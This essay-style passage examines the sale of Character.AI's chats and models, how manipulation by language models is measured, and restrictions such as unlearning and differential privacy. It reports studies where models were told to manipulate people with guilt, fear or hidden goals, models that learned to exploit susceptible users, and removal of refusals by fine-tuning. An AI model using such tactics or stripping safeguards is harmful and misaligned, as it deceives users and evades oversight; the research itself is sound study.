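In October, thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for any buyer, including that it honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). Character.AI's template contract for bidders included none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

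On 14 November, Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026) reports that the assets include all AI models and weights, users' accounts and chats, advertising and analytics data, nine patents, and the accounts through which the company earns advertising revenue. A buyer would therefore acquire the means to advertise and, assuming the models include any reward models, all four things that an outsider might want from a companion company.

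The contract followed two days later and, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), required a court order allowing the chats to change hands without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The company first asked to keep the buyer's backer confidential, then disclosed that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

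On 20 November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale would transfer users' chats along with IP addresses and, in some cases, risk scores that the company had given users it flagged. Some users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders.

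*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes the coalition's argument that state law "bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information". If the states show this, the court can't approve the sale through the ombudsman route, and the company would have to persuade the judge that its policy allowed the sale all along.

The states also asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on them. This is unusual because most of the argument about Character.AI has concerned who may read people's conversations, while this request also covers the models the company has already built from them.

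### A running platform or a sale of data

Smirks and Pangs won the 1 December auction with a bid that Character.AI values at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The price covers the brand, the app and the AI models, and is a little over 1% of what Google reportedly paid for its licence two years earlier. Disney won its licence for the $20 million it had offered.

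The company answered its critics the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), where it insisted that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, and the chats would transfer with it so that users could still reach their accounts, characters and histories. It also said that the transfer would exclude the accounts and associated data of users under 18, and that the buyer was committed to its standards of safety and privacy.

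This answer has considerable merit. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years may value the history more than anything else in the app, so deleting it to protect her could hurt her. Continuing the service is also the use most likely to pass the GDPR's compatibility test. Nissenbaum's theory would probably allow it too, because the new owner would receive the chats on the same terms as the old one.

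However, the company's answer describes what the buyer intends to do first. An investment firm can change its plans, and the November contract left it free to do so. The judge could accept the company's argument and still hold the buyer to its stated plan, by allowing the transfer of the chats only for running the app and requiring users' consent for any other use. If Smirks and Pangs wants only to run the app, this condition should not hinder it much.

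The condition would need to mention the models separately from user data. A buyer needs a working chatbot to run the app, but could run it without the right to license a reward model to an advertiser. If the buyer were bound only by promises about "user data", it could license that model and truthfully say it had never shared anyone's chats.

### What the models may have learned from minors

Excluding minors' accounts addresses the states' most emotive objection and protects those children's records from the buyer, but it may miss some chats written by minors. The company identifies minors largely by the age on the account, so the transfer may still include the records of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20. It may also include the chats of someone who joined at 16 in 2023 and is now an adult, because the company's announcement refers to accounts of under-18 users, whereas the states asked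 for protection of chats that people wrote as minors.

Excluding 2.1 million accounts from the sale may not change the models. Jones notes that Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions, and that Kentucky accuses it of using minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. If the company did so, those disclosures have already affected the weights. Leaving the accounts out of the sale doesn't reverse those adjustments, just as deleting Dana's account wouldn't reverse the ones made from her chats. The announcement lists AI models among the assets, with no exception for models trained on minors' chats.

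Minors may also have kept supplying data after the company barred them from open-ended chat in November 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint stresses that the ban was incomplete, since under-18s could still use a feature called Stories to set up scenarios between characters.

The court could ask for the models to be retrained without this material. Minors hold about a tenth of the US accounts. If they also supplied a tenth of the training examples, and if the pattern in Chai's data held here, removing those examples would reduce the gain in conversation length by only about 0.5 percentage points.

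The estimate is rough, because it is based on a pattern from a small reward model at another company, and teenagers may have written far more than a tenth of the messages. But it suggests that retraining wouldn't make the model much less skilled, and that the buyer's main cost would be computing. It also means that retraining would do very little for Tom, because a model trained on the other nine-tenths would be almost as good at keeping him talking. The case for retraining therefore depends on what the company owed the children.

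To order it, the court would need to know which models learned from which chats. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it keeps records showing, in material respects, where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents and policies applied. Jones wants the court to examine these records before any sale, and the judge probably could not rule sensibly on the models without them.

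As of 5 December 2026, the court hadn't approved either sale. Judge Shannon is due to hear arguments on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete both deals around the end of the month. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, would be entitled to buy the platform.

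## Measuring the skill and where it came from

No published test shows whether companion training makes a model better at influencing strangers. Some tests measure how persuasive a finished model is, and others measure how often it manipulates people, with or without instructions to do so. The results can differ, because a model can persuade people with accurate facts alone, or try to manipulate them with clumsy guilt trips that don't persuade. Neither kind of test shows where a model's ability came from, since a model that learned to persuade from companion users' confessions could score the same as one that learned from debating handbooks.

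### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure a model's persuasiveness is to let it talk to people and see what changes, as the British experiments did. But researchers disagree about what should count as a change. The studies that Hölbling and colleagues combined variously measured attitudes, intentions, actions, or only how effective readers thought a message was. About 76% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Readers can find a message effective without changing their minds, so scores from different trials can't be used to rank models.

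A model's safeguards also affect its score. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans each talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model was instructed to argue for or against the theory. Several leading models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. An instruction to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. A low score for GPT-5.2 would therefore reflect its training to refuse, and would reveal little about how persuasive it would be without that training. Dalmiere and colleagues removed such refusals from a downloadable model with some fine-tuning, and a fraudster could do the same.

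Asking participants what they thought of the model does little to detect manipulation. In the conspiracy experiments, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than people who had heard the case against one, and they reported more trust in AI. A company that relied on thumbs-up ratings could end up favouring the model that misled people.

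### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Google DeepMind has done the most detailed work on measuring persuasion and manipulation separately. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five turns or, in the control group, turned over cards with one-sided arguments. In one AI group, the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other, it had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive anyone.

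The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions at a small cost by giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign group, staking money on an investment strategy, or trading some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements.

When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies about policy contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. This difference often had no detectable effect on participants. On policy, both AI groups moved further than the card readers on most measures, but the two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other. Explicit instructions to manipulate did make the model more effective in some cases, including getting people to switch their preferred supplement.

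Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or encouraged people to doubt the world around them. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may also have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

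The results varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in the settings where people will use it. They didn't test companionship, romance or mental health, so their findings may not apply to Dana's conversations.

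The studies also had no group in which the model argued openly and honestly for the same position. Comparing the AI groups with the participants who read cards shows how much more effect a one-sided conversation has than one-sided reading, and much of that difference may be ordinary persuasion. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy", although the study is about manipulation.

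Google uses a smaller trial of this kind to assess new models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one with 610 British participants. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. This is weak evidence that the two were equally effective. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the share who changed their minds only if that difference was at least about ten percentage points.

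Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives the model's largest effect on beliefs as an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If a share *p* of card readers changed their minds, that ratio implies that the share among people who talked to the model was

$$\frac{3.6\,p}{1+2.6\,p}$$

That could mean a rise from 10% to 29%, or from 40% to 71%. The model card doesn't give the starting share or the ratio at which Google would become concerned, so an outsider can't tell how close the model came to that ratio.

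### Testing without people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers also have one model play the listener while another tries to influence it. Akbulut and colleagues found a higher rate of manipulative tactics in conversations generated this way than in conversations with real people, probably because simulated participants talk differently. A simulated listener also has no beliefs of its own to protect. It produces text that a person might write after changing their mind, so a model trained against it could learn to trigger that text without becoming better at persuading people.

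Automated judges are another shortcut. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find manipulative tactics, after checking its judgments against human labels on 499 replies. Those replies came only from conversations about policy, so the researchers counted tactics only in their policy studies.

A judge's mistakes matter most when manipulation is rare. Suppose that a judge catches 80% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If the true share of manipulative replies is *π*, the share it flags is

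$$0.80\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)$$

If this judge flagged 30.3% of replies, the true share of manipulative replies would be about 34%. If it flagged 8.8%, the true share would be about 5%, and more than half of the flags would be false alarms. I chose these error rates for illustration, but they show why the rate of manipulation without instructions, which matters more to ordinary users, is also harder to measure accurately.

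People and models don't always agree on which tactic a message uses. In a study by Jaipersaud and colleagues, a person and GPT-4 labelled appeals to logic, emotion or credibility. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means they would have chosen the same label about 55% of the time if the three kinds of appeal were equally common. Companion chats are probably even harder to label, because "I'll miss you" can be manipulation, affection or a line in a story, and a judge often can't tell which from the reply alone.

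Automated tests can also measure the wrong thing. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and their software found few overtly harmful replies. Such a test would miss a romance scam, just as moderation tools did when Gressel and colleagues tried them.

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal calculations. Probes need so little computation that they can run on every turn of a conversation. In invented dialogues, the signs of persuasion appeared mostly in the last turn or two, but in real conversations about charity they appeared around the middle. Developers who tuned a probe on invented dialogues might therefore look for persuasion in the wrong part of a real conversation. A probe measures whether a model can recognise persuasion, and a model that recognises it well may still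 be bad at persuading people.

Probes might help show where a skill came from. Researchers could train the same kind of probe on a model before and after companion training, then compare how well the two probes identified a listener's fears. If the second probe did better, that would suggest that the training had taught the model something about people, but not that the model used it to influence them.

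### Whether persuasion needs a safety threshold

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the dangers they must assess before releasing a model. OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI. The company later rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion and limited the tracked categories to capabilities that could plausibly cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

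Google did the opposite that September and added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Under the latest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google calls this threshold exploratory. It also sets lower "alert thresholds" as an early warning, and Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro both stayed below the one for manipulation.

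If a model did reach the main threshold, Google recommends protecting its weights as securely as those of a model that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It argues against more expensive security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. In the 2026 version, Google also introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. These cover weapons, AI research and loss of control, but not manipulation.

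Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about fourteen pages to manipulation, up from about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. The newer report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April framework, objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

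Other developers also assess manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers it alongside weapons and cybersecurity, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risk areas.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess four risks in their most powerful models: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. By signing the code, OpenAI committed to assessing a risk it had stopped tracking under its own framework. The AI Act gave the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

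The code wouldn't cover most companion companies. It applies to models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a small reward model like Chai's takes a tiny fraction of that. A companion company could train a reward model to influence people, and neither the code nor another developer's framework would require it to measure how well the model worked.

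There are some good arguments for OpenAI's decision. A threshold meant for catastrophes is a poor fit for persuasion, because nobody knows what odds ratio would endanger an election. Society also has more time to respond to a propaganda campaign than to a pathogen. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong results in trials haven't translated into persuasion in the real world. The influence operations that AI companies have described mostly fit this view, since few reached many people.

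But private conversations leave little public evidence, so a successful manipulator might be hard to detect. The evidence on persuasive ability has also grown since OpenAI's decision. Hackenburg and colleagues published their trials against champion debaters and professional canvassers more than a year later, in June 2026.

OpenAI also released its flattering GPT-4o update less than two weeks after it stopped tracking persuasion. The old framework probably wouldn't have caught the flattery, but a company that doesn't test how persuasive its models are could miss a change in their persuasiveness just as easily. Developers can measure persuasion regularly and publish the results even if nobody can yet justify a particular threshold.

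### An experiment to find the source

None of these thresholds depends on what a model learned from companion users. To find out what it learned from them, researchers would need to change only the training data.

Researchers could train one copy of a model on companion chats and an identical copy on ordinary chats about subjects such as homework, travel and cooking. Both sets would need the same number of conversations, turns and words, from users who were about equally engaged. Otherwise, differences in user engagement might explain any difference between the models. A third copy without further training would show whether training on extra conversations of any kind made a difference.

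Both copies should be trained the same way, with a reward model that learns from users' reactions. In the British experiments, imitation alone had little effect, so a comparison that used only imitation might show no difference and wrongly suggest that the companion chats were harmless.

Each copy would then talk to strangers, with no information about them beyond what they wrote. Neither the participants nor the staff would know which copy was which. The strangers would have one of three tasks:

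- **Political:** Participants rate an unfamiliar policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.
- **Commercial:** They decide what percentage of a small bonus to spend on a real product.
- **Emotional:** They describe something they have been putting off, such as calling an old friend or booking a dental appointment, and rate how likely they are to do it. The researchers later check whether they did.

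Human raters could count the manipulative tactics in a sample of the conversations without knowing which copy took part in each one. Some participants should also talk to copies that haven't been told to persuade them, because companion training might affect how often a model manipulates people unprompted even if it doesn't make the model more persuasive.

If the companion-trained copy did better only on the emotional task, its skill would be more useful to a romance scammer than to a political campaign. If it did better on all three tasks, that would be strong evidence for premises 2 and 4. If the two copies did equally well but both beat the untrained one, any company with enough ordinary chats could train a model with the same skill, and the intimacy of companion chats would matter much less.

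The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The table uses the sample-size formula given earlier for trials of user profiles, again with a standard deviation of 25 points and an 80% chance of detection. It counts only the two groups that talk to the chat-trained copies, and assumes different people do each task.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Total for one task | Total for three tasks |
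|---|---|---|---|
| 2.32 points, the reward model's gain in the British experiments | 1,800 | 3,600 | 11,000 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 19,600 | 59,000 |
| 0.43 points, the gain from personalisation in those experiments | 53,000 | 106,000 | 318,000 |

The difference would probably be smaller than 2.32 points, because that figure measured the benefit of having a reward model at all. Here both copies would have one, and only the kind of conversation would differ. One point is a more realistic target, and the 59,000 people needed to detect it are fewer than took part in the British experiments of 2025.

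Researchers would need fewer people if they adjusted for each person's initial rating. If the ratings before and after a conversation have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment multiplies the number needed by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, detecting a one-point difference would take about 3,500 people per group, or 21,000 for all three tasks.

Two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, for example because the training examples came in a different order. If such models varied in persuasiveness by a standard deviation of half a point, researchers would need at least four pairs of models to detect a one-point difference reliably, and more than twenty pairs to detect 0.43 points, however many people took part. With only one pair, they could mistake a chance difference between training runs for an effect of intimate conversations.

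Getting the companion chats would also be difficult. PIPPA, the public collection of donated Character.AI conversations, is much smaller than the data Chai used. If training a model on PIPPA showed no benefit, training on a much larger collection might still help.

### The ethics of running it

Researchers running this experiment would be deliberately trying to build a model that is better at influencing people, and they would need intimate conversations to train it. PIPPA's contributors donated their chats to a chatbot project and may not want them used to study persuasion. It would be better to ask companion users for separate consent, as a few studies of donated chats have done, although the loneliest users might be less willing to take part.

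The strangers in the trial couldn't give fully informed consent, because telling them exactly what the model was trying to do might make them resist it. Akbulut and colleagues, who faced the same problem, worked under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics and afterwards explained the study to participants with a video, written information and a compulsory quiz. Some evidence suggests that explanations can repair the damage. Costello and colleagues had increased participants' belief in conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase. But a factual correction may not help someone who feels betrayed after confiding in a model that was trying to influence them.

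Using harmless goals, such as dental appointments, would reduce the risk but make the experiment less informative about fraud. Similarly, excluding the people most likely to be harmed, such as those with a severe fear of abandonment, would protect them but might miss the largest effects. Researchers could reasonably start with less vulnerable adults and include others only with clinical support, after the first results showed that it was safe.

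Criminals would also learn from a positive result that companion data is worth stealing. The researchers could secure the models and reward data, delete them afterwards and publish only the results, but even the results might be useful to a fraudster.

The main argument for going ahead with this research is that companion companies can already do it privately. Chai and Meta have run experiments on their users to see which models hold people's attention, and a company could test persuasion in much the same way without publishing anything. If nobody does the research in public, regulators will have to decide what to do about companion training without knowing whether it makes models more persuasive.

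This argument is strong enough to justify a trial designed to detect a difference of one or two points, with consenting adults and harmless goals. It is much weaker for the largest version, which would expose up to 318,000 people to covert persuasion to detect an average effect of less than half a point. A smaller study of people who had agreed to be screened for particular vulnerabilities would probably reveal more about the risk to someone like Dana.

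## Ways to restrict the skill or its use

Companies and lawmakers can act before anyone runs that experiment, but they have to decide what to restrict. They could restrict the record of what Dana wrote, the profile her app keeps of her, the general skill in the model's weights, or the use of that skill. Many of the available methods were developed to protect records. Such a method can protect Dana very well and still do nothing for Tom, who never opened the app.

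### Keeping intimate chats out of training

A model can't learn from intimate chats if the company never trains on them. King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require developers to ask users to opt in to training. The company would still store Dana's chats and could still keep a profile of her, so this restriction limits only the skill.

Fairly good evidence suggests that leaving data out of training works better than trying to remove its effects later (unlearning), although this evidence comes from research on dangerous knowledge, not social skill. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore knowledge that a developer had tried to keep out of a model. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning when the relevant words had been removed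 from the training text as when a leading unlearning method had been used, and this advantage grew with model size. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text related to biological threats withstood up to 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found filtering much easier to undo. They trained a model with about a billion parameters after removing the fifth of its training text most related to medicine. An attacker needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to make it predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This study tested text prediction, while the other tested answers to questions about biological threats, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

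Glarou and Jaggi then added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to restore the medical knowledge, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but only about one ten-thousandth of the amount used in the model's original training. If the 43 million messages leaked from Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat averaged 20 tokens each, a full copy would contain about 400 times what the attacker needed. A social skill might take more data to restore than medical knowledge does, but a determined outsider could probably find enough.

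Intimate chats are also harder to filter than medical papers. Many take place on general-purpose assistants, between requests for recipes and homework help, so software would have to recognise them. Novels and advice forums, which teach some of the same things, would remain in the training text. A company could also obey the rule but train a reward model on users' reactions to ordinary chats, which might produce much the same skill.

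### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that only one of them contains Dana's data. A training procedure *K*, which involves some randomness, has *ε*-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible resulting models,

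$$\Pr[K(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D')\in S]$$

When *ε* is small, training on Dana's data barely changes the company's chance of ending up with any given model. Her data can make a model at most about 11% more likely at an *ε* of 0.1, but up to 7.4 times as likely at an *ε* of 2.

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the model's weights, adds up the changes from a large batch of examples, and then adds random noise to hide each example's contribution. But if 10,000 examples in the batch change the weights in the same direction, their combined effect can be 10,000 times as large as one example's, while the noise stays the same. The model therefore still learns what those examples have in common, such as how people who fear abandonment respond to a threat to leave.

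Differential privacy is supposed to work this way. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harmed her, but her premiums would have risen even if she hadn't taken part, so taking part did not cause the harm. The same finding also helps Mary by persuading her to join a programme to stop smoking, and a definition of privacy that prevented such findings would make medical research useless. Similarly, differential privacy can work as intended and still not protect Tom from a fraudster who uses what a model learned from companion users to deceive him.

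Google has tested the method on a full language model. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on a model with a billion parameters, gives an *ε* of at most 2, with a second parameter, *δ*, that allows a tiny probability of exceeding the limit. Researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and detected no case in which it continued with the original text. The method also greatly reduced the model's ability, to about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

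The drop varied by test. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the model scored 11%, compared with 40% for a similar-sized Gemma model trained without differential privacy. On SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, it scored 46%, compared with 49% for the other model, the smallest gap of the seven tests. Neither model did well on SocialIQA, where random guessing would score about 33%. The two models also differ in other ways. Still, one would expect these results if differential privacy mostly prevents a model from learning rare facts but still lets it learn common lessons about people.

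The guarantee also depends on what counts as one unit of data. VaultGemma's unit is a passage of 1,024 tokens, and Dana may have written hundreds of these. Ignoring *δ*, the limit for someone who contributed *k* passages is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With ten passages and an *ε* of 2, the limit is about 485 million, which gives almost no protection. In Google's blog post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that protecting each user would be better where data clearly map to users, as they do on a companion app. A company that advertises differential privacy should state whether it protects each passage or each person.

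In Europe, differential privacy might even make the skill easier to sell, because a strong privacy guarantee for each user would support a company's claim that its model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular data from a model that has already learned from them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the term too loosely. In their definition, if *D* is the training data and *F* is the part to forget, unlearning succeeds when

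$$\text{Unlearn}\big(\text{Train}(D),\,F\big)\;\approx\;\text{Train}(D\setminus F)$$

The resulting model should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without *F*, so a model that simply refuses to talk about *F* doesn't qualify.

Suppose Dana asks the company to make its model unlearn her chats. A model trained without them would be almost exactly as good at keeping people talking, so a perfect unlearning method would remove anything the model had memorised about her but leave that skill intact. If a regulator ordered the company to do this for all of its companion chats, a perfect method would remove whatever those chats had added, including any ability to comfort people.

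Yoon and colleagues call an ability that goes beyond the training examples a *derived capability*. They imagine a developer training a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission. After unlearning, the model might no longer reproduce those solutions but still be better at mathematics because of them, and a test that only checked for the solutions would miss this. A companion model could similarly lose every trace of Dana's sentence and still make a perfectly timed threat to leave. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing for the derived ability on new tasks and comparing the result with a model that never had the data. Nobody has yet run that experiment for companion training.

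Current unlearning methods fall well short of the definition. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested several on a six-billion-parameter model trained on scientific abstracts and computer code. One method lowered the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to forget from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. Brief fine-tuning on the same material brought accuracy back to about 77%. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also restored lost performance, though more slowly.

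When the researchers made many removal requests in a row, some models lost abilities they were supposed to keep. Fine-tuning brought everything back in some of these cases, which suggests that the information had been there all along, but in others the damage was permanent. In one case, a model seemed to permanently lose only the intended material, so selective removal may be possible, but the researchers describe it as exceptionally difficult.

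These results mostly concern text and facts. Yoon and colleagues cite research closer to a social skill, in which misleading examples were deliberately added to models' training data to make them behave badly. Removing the influence of those examples often failed to remove the behaviour. Unlearning also doesn't delete anything the app stores outside the model's weights, so the app's notes about Dana would survive. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude from a survey of the field that tests on models can't establish that information is gone from such external stores or will stay gone after later updates.

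### Orders to destroy a model

A regulator can avoid these technical problems by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The FTC first did this in 2021, in a settlement with Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition automatically for most users and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos.

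Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. Earlier settlements had cost Google $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but let both companies keep what they had built from the data.

In 2022, the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app had collected information from children under 13 without their parents' permission. The settlement required the companies to pay a $1.5 million penalty, delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it, and confirm the destruction in a sworn statement.

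Neither case shows that an order would work on a large language model. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the Kurbo order covered models and algorithms although the FTC hadn't identified any.

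The orders are worded broadly enough to cover a companion model. The Everalbum settlement, quoted in Washington Legal Foundation (2021), covers models developed "in whole or in part" from the data. Applied literally to a model trained on billions of documents, that wording could require a company to destroy the whole model because of a few thousand chats. The less the chats contributed, the harder the order would be to defend as proportionate, and a company would be more likely to fight it in court than to settle as Everalbum and WW did.

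The cost of removing the skill depends on when the chats entered training. If the company used them only in post-training, it could return to a saved version from before that point and repeat the later steps without them. Reward models are small and take little compute to retrain. But an order should also cover any chatbot that learned from the reward model's scores, or the chatbot would keep the skill. King and colleagues mention language models from the Allen Institute for AI that let data owners decide when their data are active. If a company had built its model this way and kept companion chats in a separate part, it might be able to comply without destroying the rest of the model.

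Copies are a more serious problem because a destruction order applies to the company it names, and a sworn statement can cover only what that company controls. Google has held a licence to Character.AI's technology since 2024, and anyone could have trained a new model on the app's replies. Jones notes that the states that asked the bankruptcy judge to exclude certain models from the sale cited both FTC orders. Excluding a model before the sale is easier than retrieving it from several buyers later.

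Destroying a companion can also hurt the people who use it. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) cites reports that a group of women in China suffered psychological distress in 2023 when a popular "boyfriend app" suddenly closed. A regulator could reduce the harm by giving the company time to move users to a retrained model, although some would still notice that their companion had changed.

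### Changing what the company rewards

A company can keep training its model on companion chats but stop rewarding it for holding people's attention. This affects the skill itself by changing what the model learns to achieve. In Chai's experiments, models trained with different rewards had different effects on the same users, which supports this approach.

A ban on engagement rewards wouldn't be enough, though. Williams and colleagues' models learned to exploit susceptible users from thumbs-up ratings, which a company could describe as a measure of satisfaction. A company can also select for engagement without rewarding it in training, by releasing only the versions that keep people talking longest. Meta trained its models mainly to match annotators' preferences, but it compared new models in trials that measured engagement. A rule would therefore have to cover how companies choose between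 finished models as well as how they train them.

The best alternative would be to reward replies that leave people better off, perhaps measured by asking them a week later. That would take longer, and the company would have to collect even more intimate information. It would also teach the model a lot about how to influence people, and someone else could later use that skill for a different purpose.

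### Separating companions from advertising and politics

Figueroa proposes a strict legal separation between commercial and non-commercial conversation, with a ban on undisclosed promotion in companion chats. Figueroa argues that hidden recommendations would transform the market at scale and corrupt the conversation itself, though a single one may do a user very little harm. The rule is easier to apply than most bans on manipulation, because a regulator needs to show only that someone paid for a mention and the app didn't disclose it.

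This would protect Dana from her own companion but wouldn't stop the company from using its reward model to write advertisements for Tom on another website. A broader rule could bar companies from using companion records, profiles, reward data or companion-trained models in advertising and political products. Meta's decision to use AI chats to choose the advertisements people see would violate it.

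Such a rule would be hardest to apply to general-purpose assistants that people confide in. Companies can keep two databases separate, but the same model may both console users and help write campaign leaflets. The developer could train a separate model for companionship and send intimate conversations to it, if software could recognise them. It would also have to keep that model's replies out of the training data for its other products, because a new model can learn from those replies.

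Access rules apply the same idea to outsiders. A licence could limit a buyer to using the model for companionship, forbid the buyer from passing on the reward data, and require the buyer to secure the weights. This might work with a large advertiser that fears being sued, but it won't stop a thief who runs the model on private computers, or an owner who decides to manipulate the app's own users.

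### Auditing where training data came from

Nearly all of these restrictions depend on knowing which data went into which model. A provenance audit would trace each model to its sources and check what users had agreed to at the time. For a companion company, the audit should include reward models, the reactions they were trained on, and any replies generated by one model to train another. An audit of stored conversations alone could miss the part of the system most likely to contain the skill.

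Character.AI has said it keeps records of this kind for the training data it would transfer, so the idea is practical. But a company that trained on chats unlawfully has a reason to keep poor records, so an auditor would want an independent check. One option is *membership inference*, which tests whether a model assigns a particular text a higher probability than it would if it had not been trained on that text.

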